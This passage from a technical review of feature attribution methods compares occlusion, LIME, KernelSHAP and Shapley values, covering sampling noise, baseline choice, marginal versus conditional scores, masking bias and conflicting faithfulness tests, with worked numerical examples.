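5. Measure agreement between the methods over all pairs of runs, and treat only the disagreement beyond step 4 as real.

Repeating the attributions for every input takes a lot of computing time. One of Hwang and colleagues' configurations, with 9,000 inputs, took about 24 hours per run on one graphics processor. Repeating them for a random subset of the inputs is enough to estimate the noise floor.

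For attributions in the same units, squared Euclidean distance gives an exact correction. Let D²(A, B) be the average squared distance between a run of method A and a run of method B, and let A′ and B′ be independent repeats. The squared distance between the two methods' noise-free averages is then

D²(A, B) − ½ · [ D²(A, A′) + D²(B, B′) ]

In the example, the average squared distance between occlusion and Shapley values estimated from five unpaired orders is 0.6. The same measure is 0.2 between two Shapley runs and 0 between two occlusion runs. Noise contributes the mean of these two figures, 0.1, which is a sixth of the disagreement. With 25 orders, its share falls to 4%. If occlusion were replaced by equal-weight LIME fitted to all eight masks, the true distance from the Shapley values would be zero, and all of the disagreement would be noise.

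Rank correlations have no exact correction for sampling noise, but a classical approximation divides the correlation between the two methods by √(rA · rB), where rA and rB are each method's correlation with itself between repeated runs. With Patel's values of 0.997 and 0.944, the divisor is 0.97. A correlation of 0.70 between KernelSHAP and LIME would rise to about 0.72, so noise could explain little of a disagreement that large at those budgets.

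## How does the way a feature is removed change the attribution?

Unlimited queries would eliminate sampling noise, but an attribution would still depend on what replaces the removed features. In the three-feature example, changing the baseline can move x3 from last to first in the ranking.

### Ways to make a feature absent

| Way of removing | What the model receives instead | Needed besides queries |
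|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 in a table, black in an image | nothing |
| Mean | the column's average, or the average colour | averages from real data |
| Blur | a smoothed copy of the same image | nothing |
| Deletion | a shorter text | nothing |
| Mask token | a placeholder in the word's position | nothing |
| Background sample | values from other real inputs | a set of real inputs |
| Conditional draws | values that fit the features kept | real inputs and a model of how the features depend on each other |

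Most of these replacements carry information of their own. A zero in an income column describes someone with no income. With a black baseline, the fur of a black cat receives no attribution because it is already the baseline's colour.

Averaging rows of data can produce a person who couldn't exist. Patel's income model represents occupations as whole numbers, and the average of several occupations is usually a fraction. The model's encoding step would treat that fraction as no occupation, so Patel used 40 real rows as the background instead of cluster averages.

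Deleting words from a text adds no foreign symbols, but it puts words side by side that were originally apart. Replacing the words with a placeholder keeps the rest in position, but Delaunay (2026) points out in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that generative language models never saw such a symbol in pre-training.

### Single-baseline, marginal and conditional scores

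There are three common ways to define v(S), the score when only the features in S are present. Let xS be the input's values for those features, x′ a baseline, and X a random real input:

- Single baseline: v(S) = f(xS, x′rest)
- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(xS, Xrest) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(xS, Xrest) | XS = xS ]

Suppose a 19-year-old applies for a loan, and the investigator keeps the age but removes the years of employment. The marginal score averages over the years of employment of all applicants, including people who have worked for 30 years, while the conditional score averages only over those of 19-year-olds.

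Conditional scores are the hardest to obtain because few real inputs match the kept values exactly when there are many features or the features are continuous. The investigator therefore has to use data to estimate the distribution of the removed features given the kept values.

Replacing removed features with values from a background sample gives marginal Shapley values, which equal the average of the single-baseline Shapley values over baselines drawn from the data (*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, 2022).

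The standard implementations of KernelSHAP and LIME use background data differently when they replace removed features. KernelSHAP takes all the replacement values from the same background row, so they fit each other but may not fit the kept values. LIME varies the columns of a table independently, so the new values may not fit each other or the kept values. Comparing the two methods with default settings therefore also compares two ways of removing features.

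### Changing the baseline reorders the features

In the running example, f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 + 0.3·x3 and the input is (1, 1, 1). The table compares the baseline used so far with another one, and with a background sample that contains both in equal shares:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0.3) |
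| equal mixture of the two | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0.3) |

With the baseline (1, 0, 0), removing x1 changes nothing because its baseline value is also 1. x2 has no effect either, since x1 already supplies everything x2 could add, so only x3 makes a difference. Averaging the first two rows gives the Shapley values for the mixture, which rank x3 first instead of last.

Whether the methods agree also depends on the baseline. Occlusion and the Shapley value give different attributions when the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and identical ones when it is (1, 0, 0). This agreement doesn't show that the model lacks interactions, because the second baseline never switches x1 off and so can't reveal the redundancy.

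Averaging the baselines before querying the model can give a different attribution from averaging the scores afterwards. The loan model returns 1 for incomes above $50,000 and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who earns $52,000 and two background incomes of $30,000 and $60,000, the marginal attribution for income is 1 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If the baseline is instead the average background income, $45,000, the model returns 0 for it and the attribution is 1.

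Two studies from 2026 show that the choice of baseline can greatly change attributions for neural networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple set of equations with chaotic behaviour, and finds that changing the baseline changes how important each variable looks. It concludes that neither result is wrong, because each corresponds to a different question. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compares a zero baseline with each sample's own average, for networks that model physical processes. The two attribution maps for one sample differed greatly, but the standard faithfulness scores barely changed, so they would not have helped anyone choose between the baselines.

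The purpose of the explanation can determine which background sample to use. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan probably wants a comparison with people who got one. If the background sample contains only accepted applicants, the contributions add up to the gap between this applicant's score and the accepted applicants' average score. Using all applicants instead would make the gap smaller and could change how the features rank.

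### Eight versions of the Shapley value on the same data

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in what replaces the absent features. The comparison covered logistic regressions and boosted trees on five tabular datasets, including credit and fraud data.

Replacing the removed features with values from whole background rows gave similar rankings to sampling each column separately. Setting them to zero gave different rankings from the methods that sample real data. Sampling them conditionally on the remaining features spread the attribution over more features.

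Approximation error may explain part of the conditional version's difference. To save time, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the Shapley values. For the conditional version, the top feature in these predictions matched the KernelSHAP reference only 63% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for six of the other versions.

In the study, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, also judged cases with the help of these attributions. Across 3,735 case reviews, no version reliably improved their accuracy. Participants often found the zero baseline's explanations confusing and rated the column-by-column version the clearest. Conditional values raised their confidence the most, with the odds of a higher confidence rating 1.58 times those without any explanation. User preference is therefore a poor guide to which removal method is right.

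### A score can fall because the input looks strange

Masking often produces off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Training does not guarantee how the model will respond to them.

Suppose the score in the running example drops by an extra 0.4 whenever one or more features are absent. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), occlusion then gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.7) instead of (0, 0, 0.3), and the Shapley values are about (0.63, 0.63, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). A fourth feature with no other effect on the score would get 0.4 from occlusion and 0.1 from the Shapley value. The same artefact therefore changes the two methods' attributions by different amounts, which changes how much they disagree.

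Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that such scores are real outputs of the model but argue that attributions based on them still mislead. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the score depends heavily on things like the random starting weights.

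One example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the investigator replaces the word with a mask token and measures the change in the model's score. But the training data never contained the mask token, so the model can't have learned a score for it, and every attribution is a difference from an essentially arbitrary number.

### Masked images

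Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out square patches of ImageNet photographs and recording the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When half of the patches were blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembles. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of relevant content can't be the whole explanation.

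They then ran LIME with eight different colours for the removed patches. For ResNet-50, the top features from runs with two different colours overlapped little more than those of two random explanations. LIME's sampling noise may have contributed to the low overlap, but the black patches' effect on the predictions shows that the colour itself matters.

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, which allows a cleaner form of removal. Jain and colleagues left the unwanted patches out of the set. Even with large parts of the image missing, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or changed to a related class. Leaving patches out requires changing how the model runs, so an outsider can't do it through an interface that accepts only complete images.

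*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a more recent example of masking distorting a prediction. A vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant regions changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. If p(c) is the share of complete inputs that get class c, and q(c) is the share of masked inputs, the bias is

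Σ q(c) · ln( q(c) / p(c) )

The bias is zero if masking leaves the share of scans given each diagnosis unchanged. If a model classifies half of all complete scans as healthy but 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.37. Some of this shift may not be an artefact, since random masks sometimes cover the tumour, and "healthy" is then a reasonable diagnosis. But the shift persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

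Changing what replaces a removed feature did not reliably reduce the bias. Using average colours for images and deletion for text gave inconsistent results. For tables, using the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, increased the bias on two of three datasets.

Their own remedy corrects the model's outputs. They collect the raw class scores z for many masked inputs and fit a linear correction, Wz + b, to make the predicted class match the prediction for the complete input. Separate corrections for different fractions of removed features work better than a single one. The correction reduced the bias on images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the model did. It needs no access to the weights, so it is one of the few remedies available with query-only access, provided the interface returns a score for every class.

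However, the correction is fitted to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the evidence for it, so it may hide some real effects along with the artefacts. The resulting attribution also describes the corrected model rather than the original one.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for an image baseline that removes information without making the image too unusual. They tested constant colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and other replacements. None did well on both criteria, and the replacements that removed the most information also made the images most unusual. Filling the gap with a generative model did not solve the problem either.

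Picard and colleagues also gave the classifiers images containing only the baseline. A neutral baseline should make all classes about equally likely, but for most baselines the models confidently predicted particular classes. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline optimised to leave the network's second-to-last layer at zero, which requires access to that layer.

### Masked text

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words from a text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews and pairs of sentences, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Since every method removed the same tokens, they took a larger fall as a sign that the inputs were more unfamiliar to the model.

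| Way of removing | Result | Possible with queries alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention to the token | among the best two | no |
| Mask token | among the best two | yes, if the interface accepts the token |
| Deletion | up to 4.7 points below the best | yes |
| Setting the token's internal vector to zero | up to 10.5 points below the best | no |
| Averaging over words proposed by a language model | often more than 10 points below the best | yes, with a second model |

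Realistic replacements can lower accuracy by changing a sentence's meaning, so the last result doesn't show that they are the most unfamiliar. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "wonderful" where the original had "dreadful", the new sentence is normal but has a different label. The measure therefore works better for comparing replacements that add no new content.

Hase and colleagues also trained models on masked texts as well as complete ones. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. The finding supports their explanation, since training had made masked inputs familiar.

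The advantage of the mask token probably doesn't carry over to generative language models. BERT and RoBERTa were pre-trained to fill in masked words, so the token appeared many times in their training. *ICE* (2026) tested GPT-2, an early generative model, on 100 film-review sentences. Attention-based attributions had a win rate of 59.8% when its faithfulness test deleted words, but about 13% when it replaced them with placeholder tokens. For gradient-based attributions, the rate fell from 52.8% to about 22%. Deletion is therefore the safer default for a generative model.

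The removal method matters less when only one word is removed. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for the word in a maths question that most affects a model's answer. It compares deleting the word with leaving it in place and erasing the model's stored representation of it. The two procedures gave the same word for 90.3% of questions with Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% with Gemma-3-12B.

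This fits the observation by Sridhar and colleagues that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. Occlusion's inputs, with one feature missing, usually stay closer to normal than KernelSHAP and LIME inputs with many features missing. Occlusion may therefore disagree with these methods because their inputs are more unusual, as well as because of interactions.

### The dispute over conditional filling

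Conditional scores seem to solve the problem, because they use only combinations of values that could occur. *shapr* points out that Lundberg and Lee defined their scores this way and suggested marginal scores as an approximation. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the approximation is a flaw or an improvement.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a very small example. The model is g = x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 1 half of the time. At the input (1, 1), the scores are:

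| Features present | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two definitions differ only when x2 alone is present. The marginal score averages over x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, even though x1 = 0 never occurs with x2 = 1 in the data. The conditional score uses only x1 = 1.

The Shapley value for x2 is the average of its effect when it enters first and its effect when it enters second. With marginal scores, both effects are 0. With conditional scores, they are 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25. The attributions for (x1, x2) are therefore (0.5, 0) with marginal scores and (0.25, 0.25) with conditional scores.

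Conditional removal also changes which methods agree. With marginal scores, occlusion gives (0.5, 0), the same as the Shapley value, as theory predicts for an additive model. With conditional scores, it gives (0, 0), because each feature can be worked out from the other. The correlation in the data makes x1 and x2 redundant, even though the model is very simple.

#### The case for marginal scores

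Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution should never give credit to a feature the model ignores. They see attribution as a question about cause and effect inside the computer. The inputs cause the output, and the investigator wants to know what happens when some of them take particular values. In causal notation, where do(…) means setting a value rather than observing it, this is

E[ Y | do(XS = xS) ] = E[ f(xS, Xrest) ]

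The right-hand side is the marginal score. Entering a different age into the model doesn't change the number in the employment column, even though the two features may depend on each other in the world, where no 19-year-old has worked for 30 years. On this view, researchers who replace the marginal approximation with better conditional estimates make the attribution worse.

#### The case for conditional scores

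Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that marginal scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs where nothing has constrained it. In the small example, the model h = x2 returns the same output as g for every real input. Yet the marginal attributions for h are (0, 0.5), the reverse of those for g, while the conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for both.

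In one experiment, two neural networks predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000. The second network's training discouraged direct dependence on the person's sex. The networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and had similar conditional values, but the marginal value for sex was zero in the second. More generally, explanations that rely on off-distribution inputs can be misleading when the model behaves differently on those inputs than on real ones, as *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) also shows.

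The second network may really have stopped using the column for sex, so the census result doesn't refute the marginal view. But the result does show that "the model doesn't use this column" is a weak assurance when other columns carry the same information. Someone auditing for discrimination needs to know about that information, and the conditional values reveal it.

Frye and colleagues also built a test with known answers. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features, all of which normally take similar values. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A tree-based outlier detector found every outlier. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds when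 it had the most. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

The marginal method fails here because splicing two normal points, one with high values and one with low values, creates an outlier, which is what the detector is meant to find. But the test favours conditional scores in two ways. Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which an investigator never does. They also judged the scores against why the point is unusual in the data, which may not match how the detector's trees reached their result.

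#### The choice depends on the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both definitions are legitimate. Marginal values are true to the model, and conditional values are true to the data. For a linear model with coefficients βi and feature averages μi, the marginal Shapley value is simply

φi = βi · (xi − μi)

Conditional values share credit between correlated features. For the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the marginal values are (1, 2, 3). If the features are normally distributed and x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values are (1, 2.4, 2.6). If all the features are independent, both definitions give (1, 2, 3).

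Conditional attributions can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit because it is correlated with the other features, and their attributions fell. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which features the investigator lists.

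Two experiments illustrate when each definition is useful. In the first, Chen and colleagues ranked loan applicants' features by attribution and set them to their averages one by one, starting with the largest attribution. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was nearly guaranteed, because the marginal attribution of feature i in a logistic regression, βi·(xi − μi), is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

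The second, more informative experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. However, marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

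Marginal scores are the better default for someone who can only query a model and wants to know how it works. They describe the model rather than the correlations among its inputs, and they don't require a model of the data. The investigator should still check how unusual the spliced inputs are. Conditional scores are more useful for asking what information a decision reflects, for example whether other columns stand in for a protected attribute.

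Neither marginal nor conditional values show what would happen if a person's circumstances changed. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) considers a feature that affects the output both directly and through a second feature it causes. Marginal values miss the indirect effect. Conditional values can reverse cause and effect, because observing the second feature changes what one expects of the first. Separating the direct and indirect effects requires knowing what causes what, which cannot be learned by querying the model.

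Treating strongly correlated columns as a single feature avoids much of the disagreement between the two definitions. In the example with g = x1, both definitions give the pair 0.5. They agree in general if the groups are independent of each other, even when the columns within a group are correlated. However, the attribution no longer separates the columns within a group.

### Estimating conditional scores from real inputs

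There are two main ways to estimate conditional scores. The first is to draw realistic values for the absent features and query the model with each completed input. The simplest version takes these values from real inputs that resemble the one being explained. Other versions assume the features follow a distribution such as the normal, or train a generative model to fill in the missing values.

The second way is to use regression. The conditional expectation is the best prediction of the score, in terms of squared error, from the features in S alone. This leads to a procedure that never shows the model an artificial input:

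1. Query the model with N real inputs and record the scores.
2. For each set of features S, fit a regression that predicts the score from those features only.
3. Use the regression's prediction at xS as v(S).

Every later explanation reuses the same N queries and adds only one, to score the new input. With eight features and 1,000 real inputs, that means 1,000 queries in advance. Drawing 100 completions for each of the 254 masks that keep some but not all of the features would take 25,400 queries per explanation.

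The work shifts from querying the model to fitting a regression for every set of features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) reduces this work by using TabPFN, a model pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN makes predictions for a new table without further training, so the investigator doesn't have to train a separate regression for each set.

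In most of Olsen and Christensen's comparisons, TabPFN gave the most accurate Shapley values. Where it didn't, it was only slightly worse than the best method and much faster. Its advantage was clearest when the model being explained was smooth. On simulated data with a normal distribution, methods that assumed this distribution were more accurate than TabPFN, but their accuracy dropped notably when the data followed a different one. Olsen and Christensen included every set of features in their calculations, which limited them to tables with few columns.

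Regression on real inputs needs fewer queries because it doesn't test the model on any other inputs. If x1 and x2 are equal in every real input, it can't distinguish g = x1 from h = x2, even though a single query at (0, 1) would.

For images and text, conditional filling usually uses a generative model to fill in the missing pixels or words. A good generator may restore what the investigator removed. If it redraws a dog's missing ear, the classifier's score barely changes, so occlusion gives the ear almost no credit even if the classifier relies on ears. A poor generator adds its own errors. In both cases, the attribution depends on the generator as well as the classifier being explained.

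### Checks that need only queries

An investigator can test a removal method before relying on it:

1. Query the model with the baseline alone. If it returns a confident prediction, the baseline isn't neutral. For text, the equivalent is a prompt with all the removable words missing.
2. Remove parts that should not matter, such as the blank border of a scan, in increasing amounts. If the score changes sharply, the model is either reacting to the removal or relying on something it shouldn't. Repeating the test with another replacement helps to tell which.
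3. Compare how often the model predicts each class for complete and masked inputs, at several levels of masking.
4. Compute the attribution with two reasonable replacements and compare the difference with the noise floor.

If two methods disagree even with the same baseline or background rows, the investigator can rerun both with different replacement values. If the disagreement persists, it is less likely to come from how the features were removed.

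## Can queries show which of two attributions is more faithful?

Queries can test a specific prediction from an attribution, such as how far the score will fall without the top two features. They can't show which of two attributions is more faithful in general, because reasonable tests often rank the same two attributions in opposite orders. Tests with a known answer are more convincing, but they require a model whose behaviour the investigator has partly set.

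### Tests that remove or keep the top features

Most query-only tests of faithfulness alter the input according to the attribution and record the new score:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop in score after removing the top k features. A larger drop is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the drop in score after removing everything except the top k features. A smaller drop is better.
- **The deletion curve** records the score as features disappear one at a time, largest attribution first. A lower average is better.
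- **The insertion curve** starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order. A higher average is better.
- **Faithfulness correlation** removes many sets of n features and correlates each drop in score with the sum of the removed features' attributions. A higher correlation is better.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each take one new query per value of k, and a full curve takes d − 1 queries. For text, researchers often average each of these two scores over several values of k, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The deletion scores reported earlier for GEEX come from a test of this kind.

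In the three-feature example, f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 + 0.3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), occlusion ranks x3 first and the Shapley values rank it last. The tests do not agree on which ranking is better:

| Test | Better result | Occlusion (0, 0, 0.3) | Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | higher | 0.3 | 0 | occlusion |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | higher | 0.3 | 1.0 | Shapley |
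| Sufficiency, k = 1 | lower | 1.0 | 0.3 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, k = 2 | lower | 0 | 0.3 | occlusion |
| Deletion curve, average | lower | 0.67 | 0.53 | Shapley |
| Insertion curve, average | higher | 0.97 | 1.10 | Shapley |
| Correlation, single features | higher | 1 | −1 | occlusion |
| Correlation, pairs of features | higher | −1 | 1 | Shapley |

Occlusion does better when only the top feature is removed. Removing x3 lowers the score by 0.3, while removing x1 doesn't lower it because x2 compensates. The Shapley values do better on the full deletion curve. Removing features in their order leaves scores of 1.3, 0.3 and 0, because both redundant features are gone after the second step. Occlusion's order leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 0.

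No ranking of these features is best on both curves. The best order for deletion is x1, x2, x3, which removes the redundant pair as early as possible. The best order for insertion is x1, x3, x2, because adding x2 straight after x1 gains nothing. That order is also the worst for deletion.

### Infidelity compares predicted and actual changes

The tests above mostly use an attribution's ranking. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a test that uses its values. Let I be a random change to the input, so that the model receives x − I. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by I·φ, the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

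INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

A lower score is better. The formula treats φ as a list of slopes, so the investigator must first divide each contribution by that feature's change from the baseline. In the example, every change is 1, so the values stay the same.

An investigator can also compute the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives E[I·Iᵀ]·φ = E[I·(f(x) − f(x − I))], where I·Iᵀ is the table of products of the changes in each pair of features. If the averaged table has an inverse, the solution is

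φ* = E[ I·Iᵀ ]⁻¹ · E[ I·( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]

Sarpong and Commey give this version, which needs only queries, while Yeh and colleagues' original expresses the drop in score using Integrated Gradients. In both versions, φ* comes from a linear regression of the score drops on the changes, without an intercept. This resembles LIME with the linear model forced to match the score of the original input.

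Suppose the test removes each feature in the example with probability 1/2. The averaged table then has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, the right-hand side is (0.325, 0.325, 0.275), and the solution is (0.375, 0.375, 0.175). Other removals give other winners:

| Features removed in the test | Infidelity of occlusion | Infidelity of Shapley values | Best attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, chosen at random | 0 | 0.17 | (0, 0, 0.3), which is occlusion |
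| each with probability 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | (0.375, 0.375, 0.175), at 0.08 |
| all three together | 1 | 0 | any that adds up to 1.3 |

### A test favours the method that perturbs the input in the same way

Yeh and colleagues prove that several attribution methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of change to the input. Occlusion is optimal when the test removes one feature at a time, and the gradient is optimal in the limit of tiny steps in one feature. The Shapley value is optimal when the test removes sets of features with KernelSHAP's weights. Yeh and colleagues present these results as support for their measure because it covers so many methods. But the results also mean that the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

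Once the investigator has chosen a distribution of changes, the formula for φ* gives the best attribution directly, with no need to compare LIME and KernelSHAP. Yeh and colleagues use the formula to design new methods, including one that removes square patches of an image.

Circularity is easy to miss in practice. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion on 32 datasets, using logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees. One test correlated the attributions with the changes in prediction after perturbing features, and another removed features cumulatively, in order of attribution. For models with F1-scores (a measure of accuracy) between 70% and 75%, the largest group, the averages on correctly predicted inputs were:

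| Test | Better result | Occlusion | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with changes in prediction | higher | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Cumulative removal | lower | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Occlusion often scored close to a perfect 1 on the first test. Pereira and colleagues suggest this is because the test and the method perturb features in similar ways. The three methods were practically tied on the second test, so the large gap on the first is poor evidence that occlusion was more faithful.

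The same circularity could affect the letters that banks send to rejected applicants. American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed picking the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that this procedure always produces the letter that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation that weights masks as KernelSHAP does. A bank that checked its letters with this test would find that they always passed.

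Testing with a replacement value that neither method used removes one source of bias, but the tester must still choose whether to remove features one at a time or several together. In the example, that choice alone reversed the result.

### A stable attribution can be useless

Some researchers also test whether an attribution stays similar when the input barely changes. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution within a distance r of the input:

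max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A smaller value means a more stable attribution. The investigator can estimate this value by sampling nearby inputs and explaining each one, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of samples.

Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable attribution is a constant one. A method that returned (1, 1, 1) for every input would have a max-sensitivity of zero but give no information about the model. A faithful attribution sometimes has to change abruptly. For example, if a loan model approves incomes above $50,000 and the baseline income is $30,000, occlusion gives income a value of 1 at $50,100 and 0 at $49,900.

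But stability and fidelity don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues show that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, can lower both its sensitivity and its infidelity if the averaging is moderate.

In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, LIME was generally the most stable method and KernelSHAP usually the least. But KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation on datasets that had 93 features on average and up to 1,776, so much of its instability may have been sampling noise. LIME's narrow kernel may also have made it look stable by shrinking its coefficients, as in the image experiments described earlier. To separate sampling noise from real instability, a stability test should compare how much explanations change between nearby inputs with how much they vary across repeated runs on the same input.

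### Two well-known tests need more than queries

Removal tests often produce off-distribution inputs. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", was designed to avoid this problem. Sarpong and Commey describe the procedure:

1. Compute attributions for a whole dataset and remove the top k% of features from every input.
2. Train a new model on the altered data.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after removing k% of features at random.

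One test removes the features that the attributions rank highest, trains a new model on the altered inputs, and measures its accuracy. If the attributions found the important features, accuracy should fall much further than with random removal. Retraining ensures that the altered inputs are not unfamiliar to the model being tested. Someone with query-only access can't retrain the original model, and retraining a substitute would test attributions for the substitute.

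The check that randomises a model's weights also can't be run with queries alone, but this matters little for query-only methods. The check is most useful for exposing methods that process a network's internals and return almost the same picture whatever the weights are. Two such methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed it. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so their attributions change if randomising the weights changes the scores of the masked inputs.

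### Published tests also disagree with each other

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychometrics to tests of image attributions. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the tests correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one test often ranked lowest on another. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) report in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* that the available tests also disagree for tabular classification and leave users unsure which explanation to choose.

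The disagreement persists on current models. Delaunay tested attributions for decision models, a type of language model that first appeared in September 2026. A decision model chooses among listed options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The table shows averages for Tev1-0.8B, a small decision model, on 100 inputs. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

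| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 | **0.790** |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| KernelSHAP on probabilities | 0.658 | **0.260** | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | **0.664** | 0.287 | **0.196** | 0.740 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

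Three different methods come first on the four tests. Occlusion is best on insertion but worst, apart from random order, on deletion and comprehensiveness. Delaunay concludes that the methods that remove many words at once are substantially more faithful than occlusion. The deletion and comprehensiveness results support this, but the insertion results don't.

All four methods are far better than a random order on every test, which limits the value of one proposed way to choose between tests. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two attributions higher. Measuring this requires pairs in which the more faithful attribution is already known, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the study as comparing faithful attributions with random ones. Any test in the table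 would do well on such pairs, but that wouldn't show whether it can distinguish LIME from KernelSHAP, whose comprehensiveness differs by 0.005.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another on a single input. Their example has four features and a score that never falls when a feature is added, so the contradictions don't depend on a strange model. The score of the full input is 20. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other two tests use k = 2:

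| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution wins one test. The first consists of occlusion's own values, which is why its infidelity is zero.

### The right test depends on the claim

Shanklin and colleagues write eight tests in one notation and find that the tests differ in which altered inputs they use, what counts as a good response and how they combine the responses. These choices determine what the attribution is taken to claim. For example, it could be taken to mean that the score depends on certain features or that those features are enough for the score, and one can be true while the other is false. Shanklin and colleagues therefore reject the reading of these results in which every test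 measures the same faithfulness with some error and averaging several tests would give a better measurement.

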